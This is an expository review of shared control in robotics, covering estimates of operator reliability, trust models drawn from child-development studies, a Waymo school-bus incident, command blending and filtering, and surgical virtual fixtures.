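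Newer work still has trouble with aims and habits that are not on the robot's list. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) replaces β with an estimate of how far ahead the person reasons about the robot. At the lowest level, the person acts as though the robot were not there. The robot works out its best response to that person, a more sophisticated person responds to the robot's response, and so on. The robot compares the actual movement with what each type of person would have done, giving recent evidence more weight, and chooses its action for the resulting mix of types.

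In simulation, this approach performed better than assuming the most likely type or averaging the robot's stored responses. But the probabilities cover only the operator types the robot already has, so it still assigns an operator who fits none of them to the closest one. Large prediction errors could reveal the mismatch if a designer had the robot check for them separately.

### An erratic operator or a missing concept

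Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss the person's correction and carry on when β is low. Zurek and colleagues' robot instead gives the person full control when β is low. Each response is right in some cases.

A robot should follow commands less closely when the operator really is erratic, for example because of a tremor or a faulty joystick, but more closely when it lacks the concept the operator cares about, because the operator is then acting on information the robot lacks. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that lacked relevant concepts sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. If someone driving a robotic wheelchair swerves around a coffee spill that the robot can't see, the swerve looks like bad steering, and the robot's correction would steer the wheelchair into the spill.

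Zurek and colleagues admit that an extremely noisy operator pursuing a familiar aim might seem to be doing something new. Their robot would then withdraw its help from a person who probably needs it more than most. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing concept from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

They also found examples of the second kind of failure. They asked people to move a cup while keeping it close to the table. The robot's formula added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the path it rated best dropped straight to the table and then slid along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as people normally do, and the robot treated their movements as noisy. The operators were competent and the robot had the right concept, but its formula described the concept badly.

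A high β can also be misleading. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list of features. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was on the list, so the robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop.

Adding a third explanation to the earlier example shows how much depends on the robot's list of explanations. The robot now allows a 5% chance that the operator is reliable but the robot's own values are backwards, so the action it rates at −1 is really worth 1. The other two explanations keep their nine-to-one ratio.

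| Operator's choices so far | Reliable, robot's values right | Erratic | Reliable, robot's values backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| "Worst" action once | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| "Worst" action twice | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |
| "Worst" twice, then "best" | 5% | 80% | 15% |

With only two explanations available, the robot assigned a probability of almost 98% to the operator being erratic after two choices. When a third explanation is added, that the robot itself is mistaken, it assigns 81% to that explanation on the same evidence. In practice, a robot can rarely specify the third explanation this precisely, because it can't identify the concept it is missing.

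### Tests that could separate them

The last row of the table suggests testing whether the strange choices are consistent. The operator's third choice contradicted the first two, and the robot went back to treating her as erratic. Random errors vary, but someone who cares about something the robot can't represent will tend to depart from its predictions in the same way each time. The test requires repeated observations in varied situations, and Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a very flexible list of aims can find an explanation for almost any single input. Consistency also doesn't prove that the operator is right, since a wheelchair user who always pulls to the left may have a weak right hand.

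To deal with that case, the robot could check whether the unexpected commands coincide with something in the environment. If the user swerves at the same spot in the corridor and stops doing so after somebody mops the floor, a spill explains the swerving better than an unsteady hand does. The robot could also watch the person do a task with a known goal. A high β on that task and a low β on an unfamiliar one later would suggest that the robot's model lacks a concept, unless the person had become tired in between.

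Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test its own model of the operator's preferences. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulations) and checks how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first it received. A robot that adopts the preferences that best explain a single order should follow nearly all of them, since almost any order makes sense under some set of preferences. If it would have refused many, it is probably missing concepts and should go on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when concepts were missing, and just as well when they were not. The test can distinguish missing concepts from an erratic operator only if even an erratic operator rarely gives orders that no preferences could justify. If the robot's model has few concepts, a careless person might give many such orders.

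A robot can also learn the supposed new aim and check whether that aim predicts what the person does next. Zurek and colleagues' robot did something similar. It learned a new task from demonstrations, and its β for that task then rose as it watched the person perform the task again. β should not rise in this way if the robot has learned an "aim" from random movements.

Sometimes a robot cannot work out what a person wants, however long it watches them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study people who teach a robot by demonstration. They give each feature its own β, since a person may take great care over one part of a task and neglect another. The probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's β multiplied by how much the person values that feature. If the product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature, or may care but not have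 attended to it. For example, somebody who carries a cup of coffee past a laptop at varying distances may be happy with any distance, or may have been concentrating on not spilling the coffee.

Merker and colleagues' solution is for the robot to ask about features it is unsure of. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature either did or did not matter. If the distance to the laptop varies suspiciously, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain about that distance and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. If the person now keeps clear of the laptop every time, the earlier variation was due to inattention. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's preferences better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations. *Asking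 Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a similar approach, but has people choose between two possible motions. It also treats poor teaching as a local gap in what the person has shown, not as noise spread evenly over everything they do.

This kind of question suits a teaching session better than a moving wheelchair. It also works only for features on the robot's list. Merker and colleagues' robot can ask about the laptop because a person, or a language model that suggested relevant features, put distance to the laptop on that list. A robot with no concept of a spill would have to ask an open question, such as why the person turned, and then understand the answer.

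## Deciding which people to believe

A robot that asks a person a question has to decide whether to believe the answer. Psychologists call such a person an informant, and the robot needs to estimate how likely the informant is to be right. Some robotics researchers have based these estimates on experiments with preschool children, who rely on adults for many facts they cannot check themselves.

### How young children choose whom to believe

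Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, ran three experiments with 119 children. In the first, a previously accurate speaker and a previously inaccurate one gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds asked the accurate speaker for the name, accepted her answer and expected her to be right in future, but three-year-olds did not. In the second, both age groups preferred a knowledgeable speaker to an ignorant one. The third extended the finding from words to non-verbal information.

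Few people are always right or always wrong, so *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) varied how often each speaker erred. In the first experiment, 41 children watched films in which two women named four familiar objects, such as a spoon or a ball. The women then gave different invented names for unfamiliar objects, and each child said which woman they would ask and which name they thought was right.

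Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every condition, including a later one in which the two had been right 75% and 25% of the time. Three-year-olds preferred her only when one of the women had never made a mistake, and chose at random when the women had been right 75% and 0% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds mistrust anyone who has made a single error, while four-year-olds keep track of how often each person errs.

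In 2011, Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman studied deception with 90 children aged three to five. The children watched a video in which an adult told another adult which of two boxes contained stickers. A "helper" always pointed to the right box and a "tricker" to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child. According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011), three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers. Four-year-olds could identify the tricker as a liar but often still took the advice. Only five-year-olds applied what they had seen to their own game, but they trusted the helpers just 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

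### A robot in the child's place

Patacchiola and Cangelosi modeled this sticker game in 2016. In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues extended the model and tested it on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables influence which. It has four variables, or nodes: where the informant believes the sticker is, where the informant points, where the robot believes the sticker is, and where the robot searches. Each has two possible values, one for each hiding place. The informant's belief influences where the informant points, and the robot's search depends on its own belief and on the informant's pointing.

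The robot recognises informants by their faces and builds a separate network for each. In the tests, Vinanzi and colleagues told each informant to be either always right or always wrong. The informant sat across a table from Pepper and placed a sticker on one of two marked positions. Pepper asked where the sticker was, searched wherever the informant pointed and recorded the result. Each informant did this six times, placing the sticker three times in each position.

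The robot then turns these six rounds into probabilities by counting. The published values match a count that adds one to every possible outcome, so that a few observations never produce complete certainty. With a helper, the sticker was on the left and the helper pointed left in three rounds. Left was the correct place to search in all three, which gives a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The helper never pointed left when the sticker was on the right, so the probability for that case stays at (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 0.5. When the helper next points left, the robot doesn't know where the sticker is, so it gives the two cases equal weight. Their average is 0.65, so the robot searches on the left.

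The tricker pointed left only when the sticker was on the right. The same count gives 0.2 for that case and 0.5 for the case that never occurred. The average is 0.35, so the robot searches on the right, where the sticker is.

Vinanzi and colleagues gave the robot a second setting, with what they describe as an immature theory of mind, to represent a younger child. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute to others beliefs and intentions that differ from one's own. With the mature setting, the robot records a misleading suggestion as a deception, meaning that the informant knew where the sticker was and pointed elsewhere. With the immature setting, it records that the informant believed the suggestion.

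| When the informant points left | Probability of searching left | Probability that the informant believes it is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Helper, either setting | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Tricker, mature setting | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Tricker, immature setting | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The immature robot ends up with the same numbers for both informants and keeps falling for the trick. Vinanzi and colleagues present this as reproducing the results for younger and older children. The match is only rough, because the mature robot follows every helper and no group of children was that consistent. The researchers also choose the maturity setting themselves, so the experiment does not show how a child or a robot might get from one stage to the next.

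In his doctoral thesis, *A Developmental Model of Trust in Humanoid Robots* (2018), Patacchiola placed a Bayesian network inside a larger learning system, which used the network's output as an internal reward. He used this system on another humanoid, iCub, to replicate a developmental experiment. In *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (2022), Patacchiola and Cangelosi say that such abilities become critical as artificial systems spread into real-world settings.

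The sticker game is much simpler than those settings. The robot learns within seconds whether the advice was right, which rarely happens with advice about a patient's medication, for example. It also has only two boxes to choose between, so if somebody always points to the wrong one, the robot knows where to look. With ten boxes, each lie would rule out only one.

### First opinions of strangers

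When Pepper meets somebody new, it has no past rounds with them to count, so it uses rounds it remembers with other people. The program scores each remembered round by how surprising it was given that person's record, then divides the score by one plus the time since the round. It discards the rounds with the lowest scores and keeps one copy of most of the others. It keeps two or three copies of those with the highest scores, so a sudden lie from a reliable person counts for more than another routine truth.

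The program then draws five of these rounds at random. Surprising rounds are more likely to be drawn because they have been copied. It adds a mirror image of each drawn round, with left and right swapped, to avoid a bias towards one side. These ten rounds form the stranger's network. Vinanzi and colleagues wanted the robot to have "a firm but changeable prejudice" about new people.

The researchers tested this only in simulation. Each simulated robot met eight informants and then generated 100 networks for a stranger, which they scored from −1 (distrust) to 1 (trust).

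| Earlier informants | Average trust in a stranger |
|---|---|
| 8 helpers | 0.53 |
| 6 helpers, 2 trickers | 0.19 |
| 4 helpers, 4 trickers | −0.01 |
| 2 helpers, 6 trickers | −0.24 |
| 8 trickers | −0.53 |

The averages move in the expected direction, but drawing five memories at random adds a lot of variation. After six helpers and two trickers, the scores varied enough (standard deviation 0.23) that some networks must have distrusted the stranger.

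Starting with a prejudice is reasonable when most of the people a robot meets are alike, but it is less fair to an honest newcomer whose predecessors were trickers. The robot goes from distrust to trust only when helpful rounds outnumber misleading ones. If the ten borrowed rounds stay in the record, the newcomer would have to give eleven honest suggestions before the robot trusted them, and until then it would mostly search in the wrong place. A hospital robot that had been teased by one ward's visitors might also distrust the next ward's nurses.

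### Mistakes and lies

In each round, the robot records only where the sticker was and what the informant suggested, so an informant who confuses left and right leaves the same record as one who lies. With the mature setting, the robot counts both as deception. Vinanzi and colleagues say that estimating the informant's belief lets the robot tell trickery from innocent error, but it is hard to see how it could.

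Once the informant has pointed, the informant's belief also has no effect on where the robot searches, which depends only on the pointing and the robot's own belief. A program that counted each informant's right and wrong suggestions for each position would search in the same places. The extra node helps the robot predict what an informant thinks and would say, which might be useful in other tasks.

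In the sticker game this confusion is harmless, because doing the opposite of what a consistently wrong person says works whether they are mistaken or lying. Elsewhere the difference matters, because people tend to make mistakes about things they could not see or do not understand, and to lie when they have something to gain.

Children can already use some of this information. *Gaining Knowledge via Other Minds* describes experiments in which children believed what an informant told them about the colour of a hidden toy if she had looked at it, but not if she had only felt it. The reverse was true when she told them how soft it was. To do the same, a robot would need to represent what the informant had access to, and the sticker network has no variable for that.

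A competent liar is harder to detect because they know the truth and can choose when to lie. Suppose an informant gives Pepper six honest suggestions and then starts lying, alternating between the two positions. Pepper keeps following them until the number of lies equals the number of honest suggestions, so they can mislead it six times in a row. Pepper's memory gives extra weight to surprising betrayals only when it forms an opinion of a stranger, so each lie counts once in the liar's own record.

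Checking accuracy is a weak defence against such people because a good liar needs the same knowledge as an honest expert. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* reports field experiments in which strangers tried to get children aged three to six to leave with them. Most five- and six-year-olds refused when the stranger's information was inaccurate. That reaction is sensible, but it would not protect them from a dangerous stranger who got the facts right.

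The robot trials used only informants who were always right or always wrong, so they did not test whether a robot can tell a mistaken person from a liar, or an honest person from a competent liar. To make these distinctions, a robot would need evidence about what the person knew and what they stood to gain. A record of past answers does not provide that evidence. To catch a competent liar in time, the robot would need it before the lie that mattered.

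### Asking remote staff about a school bus

Driverless taxis on public roads already ask people for information. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The NTSB says that after a driverless car operated by Waymo hit a student pedestrian, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

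Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* quotes Waymo's description of the service, in which agents propose a "path for the vehicle to consider". The word "consider" implies that the car may decline. Declining would not be an override in the usual sense, because the agent would have given advice, not a command. Futurism argues that the agents still make major decisions about where the car goes.

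The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that acted on a wrong answer from its remote staff. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus, and the Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed, and no crash occurred.

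Waymo had told regulators a month earlier it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Texas officials had by then counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In this case the car stopped at first, then moved on after a person gave it the wrong information. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain the agent's answer.

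The developmental models would not have helped much. A robot with the mature setting would have recorded the "No" as a deception, although nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the agent lied. If the agent had a long record of correct answers, the robot would have believed the "No."

A more useful model would have weighed the agent's reliability against the car's own evidence and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the car had been 80% sure the signals were on, and agents answered such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals were on would still be about 17% (0.04 / 0.23). If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1%. A "No" would bring it that low only if agents were wrong on at most about one in 400 such questions.

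It would be difficult to show that an agent was that reliable. Someone who was wrong once in 200 answers on average would still have about a 13% chance of answering 400 questions in a row correctly. The questions would also have to be about bus signals, since an agent who is good at choosing a lane may still misread a stop arm. And somebody would have to check each answer afterwards, because the car could drive away safely even if the answer was wrong.

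The model would also have needed information about what the agent could see. The first three vehicles passed in the lane between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the signals. If the agent was looking at the car's own camera images, a poor view would have misled both the model and the agent, and the agent's answer would be weaker evidence than one from somebody standing in the street.

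The other drivers also gave the car information. Several vehicles passing a bus might suggest that its signals are off, and in The Star's account, their passing prompted the car's question. But those drivers may have been copying one another, in which case the four vehicles are not four independent pieces of evidence.

The wording of the question made the answer harder to use, because a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. If the car had asked the two questions separately, it could have compared each answer with what its own sensors detected. Letting agents reply that they cannot tell would also help. Even the three-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's study, who did not favour an accurate speaker over an inaccurate one, preferred a knowledgeable speaker to an ignorant one.

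## Blending or filtering an operator's commands

An estimate of an operator's reliability matters only if it changes how the machine moves. If a driverless car rates an answer from its remote staff as unreliable, it can wait behind the school bus, but a robot arm or a wheelchair receives new commands many times a second and has to respond to each one. Designers can program it to blend the operator's command with one of its own, or to filter commands by letting each one through or blocking it.

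### The blending rule

Mixing usually takes the form of a weighted sum:

executed command = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × robot's command

The weight α is the robot's share of control and runs from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5 and a wheelchair user steers 30 degrees to the left when the robot would have gone straight, the wheelchair turns 15 degrees to the left.

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older kinds of assistance are special cases of this rule. When a robot arm takes over for the last few centimetres of a grasp, α jumps from 0 to 1. A virtual fixture, a software guide that some surgical robots use, mixes the operator's movement with the nearest movement along the permitted path, and α sets how stiff the guide feels.

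Under this rule, the two commands can cancel out. If the operator pushes forwards and the robot pushes back equally hard with α at 0.5, nothing moves. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can always escape the deadlock by trying a different command, unless the robot responds to every possible command with its exact opposite, weighted to cancel it.

### Inferring the goal and setting the weight

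To work out its own command, the robot has to guess what the operator wants to reach. It could pick the object nearest to its hand. Dragan and Srinivasa also describe a method that compares the operator's route so far with the most direct route to each object.

Suppose the hand starts 100 cm from a cup and 140 cm from a bottle. The operator moves it 60 cm, which leaves it 50 cm from the cup and 80 cm from the bottle. The cup is still nearer, but reaching it this way involves a detour of 10 cm (60 + 50 − 100), while the route to the bottle is direct. If the two objects were equally likely targets at the start and each 10 cm of detour makes a route about 2.7 times less likely, the robot calculates a 73% probability that the operator wants the bottle.

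The robot's confidence in its guess then sets α. One measure Dragan and Srinivasa propose is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D at 50 cm, confidence is 0.6 when the hand is 20 cm away. Confidence rises as the hand approaches the predicted object, whether or not the prediction is right, so if the robot predicts a cup, someone reaching past it for the salt will meet the most resistance beside the cup. In Zurek and colleagues' experiment, assistance that grew with closeness similarly pulled people towards the wrong place.

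Designers have tried many other ways to set the weight. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) fixes it at 0.5, so the operator and an obstacle-avoidance program always contribute equally, however good the operator is. The weight could also depend on the distance to the nearest obstacle, with the robot's share growing as a wheelchair approaches a wall. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) recommends basing the weight on the robot's confidence both in itself and in the user.

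*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) estimates the goal from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion. It then sets the level of autonomy according to the entropy of that estimate, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible goals. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) raises α, the robot's share of control, as the robot's confidence grows, but caps it at 0.8 so that the operator always keeps some influence. An operator who wants the robot to do the work can let go of the controls.

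*BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for teaching a robot by correcting it as it works, gives the person more control when their actions differ from the robot's, when they push hard, or when the situation is unlike the robot's training data. It treats disagreement as a sign that the robot needs correcting, which makes sense when the person is teaching but would be risky if an operator's hand had slipped.

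### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar and has to pass at least 0.7 m from the pillar's centre to clear it. The user steers to pass 1 m to the left, while the robot plans to pass 1 m to the right. Both routes are safe, but most mixtures of them are not:

| Robot's share (α) | Where the wheelchair passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m to the left | Clear |
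| 0.1 | 0.8 m to the left | Clear |
| 0.3 | 0.4 m to the left | Collision |
| 0.5 | Straight at the centre | Collision |
| 0.8 | 0.6 m to the right | Collision |
| 1 | 1 m to the right | Clear |

Any weight between 0.15 and 0.85 causes a crash. Better estimates of the user's reliability don't help much here, because a moderately reliable user gets a moderate weight.

Trautman (2015) analysed this failure in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. If the robot and the operator have similar shares of the blended command, the result can be unsafe. If the robot's share is much larger, it overrides even a safe choice by the operator, and if the operator's is much larger, the robot gives no real assistance. Trautman proved that when either party has more than one plausible path, blending the single most likely path of each is not, in general, the best compromise between safety, efficiency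 and agreement with the operator.

His alternative is for the robot to consider several safe paths and score each on its own merits and on how close it comes to what the operator seems to want. In the pillar example, the robot might rate the right-hand path at 0.6 and a left-hand path at 0.4. Suppose the operator's path is 0.1 m from the left-hand one and 2 m from the right-hand one, and the robot penalizes disagreement by multiplying each rating by exp(−distance²). The scores are then about 0.40 for left and 0.01 for right, so the robot goes left, although it would have gone right on its own.

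Trautman also objects that some blending methods use the same evidence twice. The robot infers a goal from the operator's commands, plans a path to it, and then averages that path with the same commands. This is a mistake if the weighted sum is meant to be the best estimate of what the operator wants. A designer might still do it to leave the operator more control than the evidence would justify. Trautman's paper is mathematical and reports no experiments.

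A robot could also avoid the middle by choosing one command or the other. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) defines a robot's autonomy by the probability that it follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning, and coordinates this probability with the person's trust in the robot. A robot that follows such instructions half the time would pass the pillar on one side or the other, but its operator could not predict which side.

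### Acting before the goal is clear

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, apply a similar idea to goals. Their robot considers every possible goal instead of picking the most likely one. For each possible action, it adds up the estimated remaining cost of reaching each goal, weighted by that goal's probability, and a penalty for departing from the operator's command.

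This lets the robot help before it knows what the operator wants. If a cup and a bottle both stand ahead of the robot's hand, moving forwards brings the hand closer to both, so the robot can help even when each has a 50% chance of being the goal. A method that waits until it is confident in one goal would leave the operator to make that movement alone.

Javdani and colleagues update the probabilities only from the operator's inputs, not from the arm's motion. Otherwise, a robot that pushed the arm towards the cup would treat that movement as evidence that the operator wanted the cup, and its own action would make it more confident.

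Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with this method than with blending, and gave significantly less input. The experiment did not test the pillar problem, because the robot's penalties depended only on distance to the objects and departure from the operator's command. To steer round a pillar, the robot would also need a penalty for hitting it.

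### Letting a command through or blocking it

A filter never mixes the two commands. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) describes one for a task in which people move a simulated cart from side to side to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The person's arm rests in a powerful robotic device, and many times a second the program accepts the person's push or rejects it whole. When it rejects a push, the device applies an equal and opposite force, so the cart keeps its current speed.

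Fitzsimons and colleagues tried two tests for accepting a person's push. The stricter test accepts a push only if it goes in roughly the same direction as the action an optimal controller would take at that moment. The more permissive test predicts what would happen if the push acted for an instant and the optimal controller then took over. It accepts even a poor push if the controller could still recover within a short time.

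If the controller would steer right around the pillar, the strict test rejects the user's safe turn to the left, and a wheelchair that then kept its speed and direction would hit the pillar. The permissive test would probably accept the left turn, because the controller could continue safely from there. Fitzsimons and colleagues suggest the permissive test for wheelchairs, whose users may need flexibility, and the strict one for rehabilitation, where a therapist may want to teach a standard movement.

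Forty people did the pendulum task both with and without the strict filter, in sessions about a week apart. They got the pendulum up in 79% of trials with the filter and 35% without. The filter stored no estimate of anyone's skill, but it rejected fewer pushes from people who were doing well. Success with the filter is weak evidence of skill, because the researchers developed the filter from a program that turned random noise into useful control by cancelling whatever pushed the wrong way, so even a careless operator could benefit.

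It had modest effects as a teaching tool. A week after training, people who had used the strict filter succeeded no more often than people who had practised alone. The filter users started the second session with somewhat better control of the pendulum, but the others caught up.

A safety filter intervenes less, because it checks only whether a command would lead to a forbidden state. It would let the wheelchair user pass the pillar on either side. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) tested such a filter, which has no model of the user's task. With it, participants kept the robot safe for longer, and they generally agreed that it helped them carry out the commands they intended. Emergency braking systems in cars intervene even later, when a collision is close.

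### Trusting one operator more than another

None of these filters depends on who is operating the machine. In *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control of Crane*, Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) instead adjusted the machine to each operator's record. Operators guided a load on a string through a simulated maze with a joystick. An automatic controller followed the operator's path about a second later and kept the load from swinging too much.

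After each maze, the program measured how far the load had strayed from the operator's path and updated its trust in the operator, a number between 0.1 and 1. It multiplied the operator's speed by this number and used it to smooth out quick movements. At full trust, movements of up to 3 cycles a second got through. At a trust of 0.5, the speed halved and the limit fell to about 0.46 cycles a second.

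The researchers recruited 22 people and removed two who had misunderstood the task. For one group, trust stayed fixed after a short introduction, while for the other it changed after every maze. The groups did not differ significantly in the easy and medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, the controller's effort was significantly lower for the group with changing trust.

Broad and colleagues' only measure of performance was the controller's effort, not the person's. They acknowledge that slowing and smoothing the input can make the task take longer. A slow path is also easier to follow, so some of the drop in effort might come from slowing people down. However, they report that effort fell both among the seven people whose trust ended higher and among the three whose trust ended lower. These groups are small, and effort also fell in the group with fixed trust as people gained practice.

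After each maze, the published formula adds a fixed learning rate times a probability to the old trust value. Since a probability can't be negative, the formula can only move trust in one direction, but trust both rose and fell. The program must have done something that the formula does not show.

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) describes a mobile robot that estimates both its trust in the operator and the operator's trust in it. When their plans conflict, the robot uses these estimates to adjust its degree of automation continuously. Twenty people drove the robot in a navigation task. Workload was 14.3% lower and usability 9.9% higher than with a system that switched control between person and robot. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the trust estimates and how much from replacing an abrupt switch with a gradual change. A comparison with a gradual system that doesn't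 estimate trust would be more informative.

### Control against performance

Better performance doesn't always make people like the assistance. The ten people in Javdani and colleagues' experiment recognised that they were faster with the new method, but tended to prefer blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), their average preference was 2.9, which was not statistically significant in such a small group. They also felt more in control with blending. One participant learned to work faster with the new method but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

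Earlier studies disagreed about whether people prefer autonomy or manual control. You and Hauser found that people preferred a fully autonomous robot for a complicated movement, while Kim and colleagues found that people preferred manual control for grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that task difficulty explains the difference. In their experiment with eight people, strong assistance seemed preferable for hard tasks, and opinions were divided for easy ones. Javdani and colleagues' result fits this only partly, because their new method was faster even though grasping was easy enough with either method.

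In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), either the operator or the robot could switch control between them. Trust in the system grew as operators used it. Operators with an average or strong belief that their own actions determine what happens to them were comfortable letting the robot navigate, though they might have been expected to resist.

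Operators can also resist a robot's assistance because its information is out of date, rather than because they dislike assistance in general. In experiments with a similar system, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) found that operators often left the route to a destination they had set themselves, because they wanted to explore or move freely. A robot that still has the old destination may treat the detour as bad driving and try to take over.

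### Whether operators notice

Operators notice some interventions more easily than others. When Fitzsimons and colleagues' device blocks a push, the person feels resistance. In an earlier touchscreen version, the software cancelled the input without pushing back. Blending may be harder to notice than either, because the robot still moves almost as the operator asked.

Evidence on whether operators notice a robot changing their commands is mostly indirect. Javdani and colleagues didn't tell participants how the two methods worked, but some noticed unexpected motion and said they had to compensate for it. The participants had experience in robotics and were using a method that helped from the start of each movement, so a novice might miss a subtler correction. Questionnaires usually ask whether people felt in control, and a person might say yes because the robot followed their commands or because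 they never noticed it changing them. Participants in the 2026 study of gaze and arm motion reported high perceived control, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they noticed any changes to their commands.

An operator who doesn't notice the blending may still adapt to it. Suppose a driver wants to drift left at 0.2 metres a second, the robot is steering right at 0.2 and α is 0.5. She has to command 0.6 to the left, three times what she intends, to get that motion. If she learns to do this, a robot that treats her commands as what she wants will infer that she wants to go much further left than she does. If α then suddenly drops to 0, the vehicle will lurch left at three times the intended speed. *BlenDAgger* changes its weight gradually so that the person has time to react.

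Unnoticed assistance can also mislead people about their ability. Fitzsimons and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who received too much guidance made less effort and learned less. Their own participants succeeded more than twice as often with the filter as without it. An operator who credited this improvement to her own skill would be unprepared if the filter failed.

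## Surgical robots that limit or smooth the surgeon's hand

Surgeons who operate with robots are usually highly trained, but the robot still changes what their hands do. It may keep a bone cutter inside a planned shape or filter out hand tremor. The crane controller slowed some operators based on records of their past performance, whereas surgical robots need no such records and apply their limits to professors and trainees alike.

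### Virtual fixtures

Rosenberg (1993), in *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments*, described software surfaces and sounds that help a person control a distant robot. In a longer report for the US Air Force, *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (1992), he compared them to a ruler, which makes a line straighter and quicker to draw and protects the work if the knife or pencil slips. Rosenberg imagined a surgeon operating from a distance with something like a pane of glass passing through the patient's body. A groove in the pane would guide the scalpel, and the pane would keep the blade from going too deep. The surgeon could put it in place with one button and remove it with another.

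Eight people tested simple fixtures made of simulated surfaces and sounds. Each wore an upper-body exoskeleton that controlled a remote robot arm, and used the arm to put pegs into holes. The best of several fixtures improved performance by 70% on a measure that combines speed with the precision the movement requires. In this task, the right place for the peg was known in advance.

*Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014) surveys later work under both names. It describes a controller that monitors the robot in relation to its task and regulates motion differently in different directions. It divides the work into defining the constraint, evaluating the tool's position relative to it, and enforcing it. The surgeon feels the enforcement but will find it harder to notice a mistake in the definition, such as a misplaced boundary.

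Fixtures also differ in purpose. Guidance fixtures help the user move along a desired path or surface, while forbidden-region fixtures keep the tool out of part of the workspace and have no effect elsewhere (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007, *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*).

### How a fixture changes a push

The simplest control law suits a robot that holds the same tool as the surgeon and measures how hard she pushes on it. Without a fixture, the tool moves at a speed proportional to the force, so it stands still when nobody pushes. A guidance fixture splits the force into a part along the path and a part across it:

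velocity = k × (force along the path + c × force across the path)

The number k converts force into speed. The factor c ranges from 0, where the tool cannot leave the path, to 1, where there is no guidance. This amounts to blending only in the direction that leads off the path.

Suppose k is 2 mm a second for each newton, and the surgeon pushes with 5 newtons at an angle, so that 4 newtons act along the path and 3 across it. The tool moves along the path at 8 mm a second whatever c is. It also drifts sideways, at 3 mm a second if c is 0.5 and 0.6 mm a second if c is 0.1. After 40 mm along the path, it is 15 mm off course with the weaker guidance and 3 mm off with the stronger.

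Strong guidance also makes it hard to leave the path on purpose. To move straight across the path at 6 mm a second, the surgeon needs 3 newtons of force without guidance. With c at 0.1, that rises to 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag. With c at 0, the surgeon cannot move across the path, however hard they push.

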